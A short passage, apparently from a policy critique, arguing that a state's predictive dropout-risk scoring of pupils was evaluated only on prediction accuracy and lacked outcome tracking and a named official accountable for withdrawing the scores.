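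Real use produced plenty of evidence, mostly about prediction. To learn how the predictions affected pupils, schools would have had to record what help each pupil received, and check attendance and passed courses every term instead of waiting four years for graduation figures. They should also have asked pupils whether the label had changed how teachers treated them.

The published evaluation names no official who had to act if the system didn't help. Someone at the state's education department should have been required to withdraw the individual scores by a fixed date if the trial missed its target, and to spend the money on the schools with the most dropouts instead. Just five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and finding them didn't require a score for each child.
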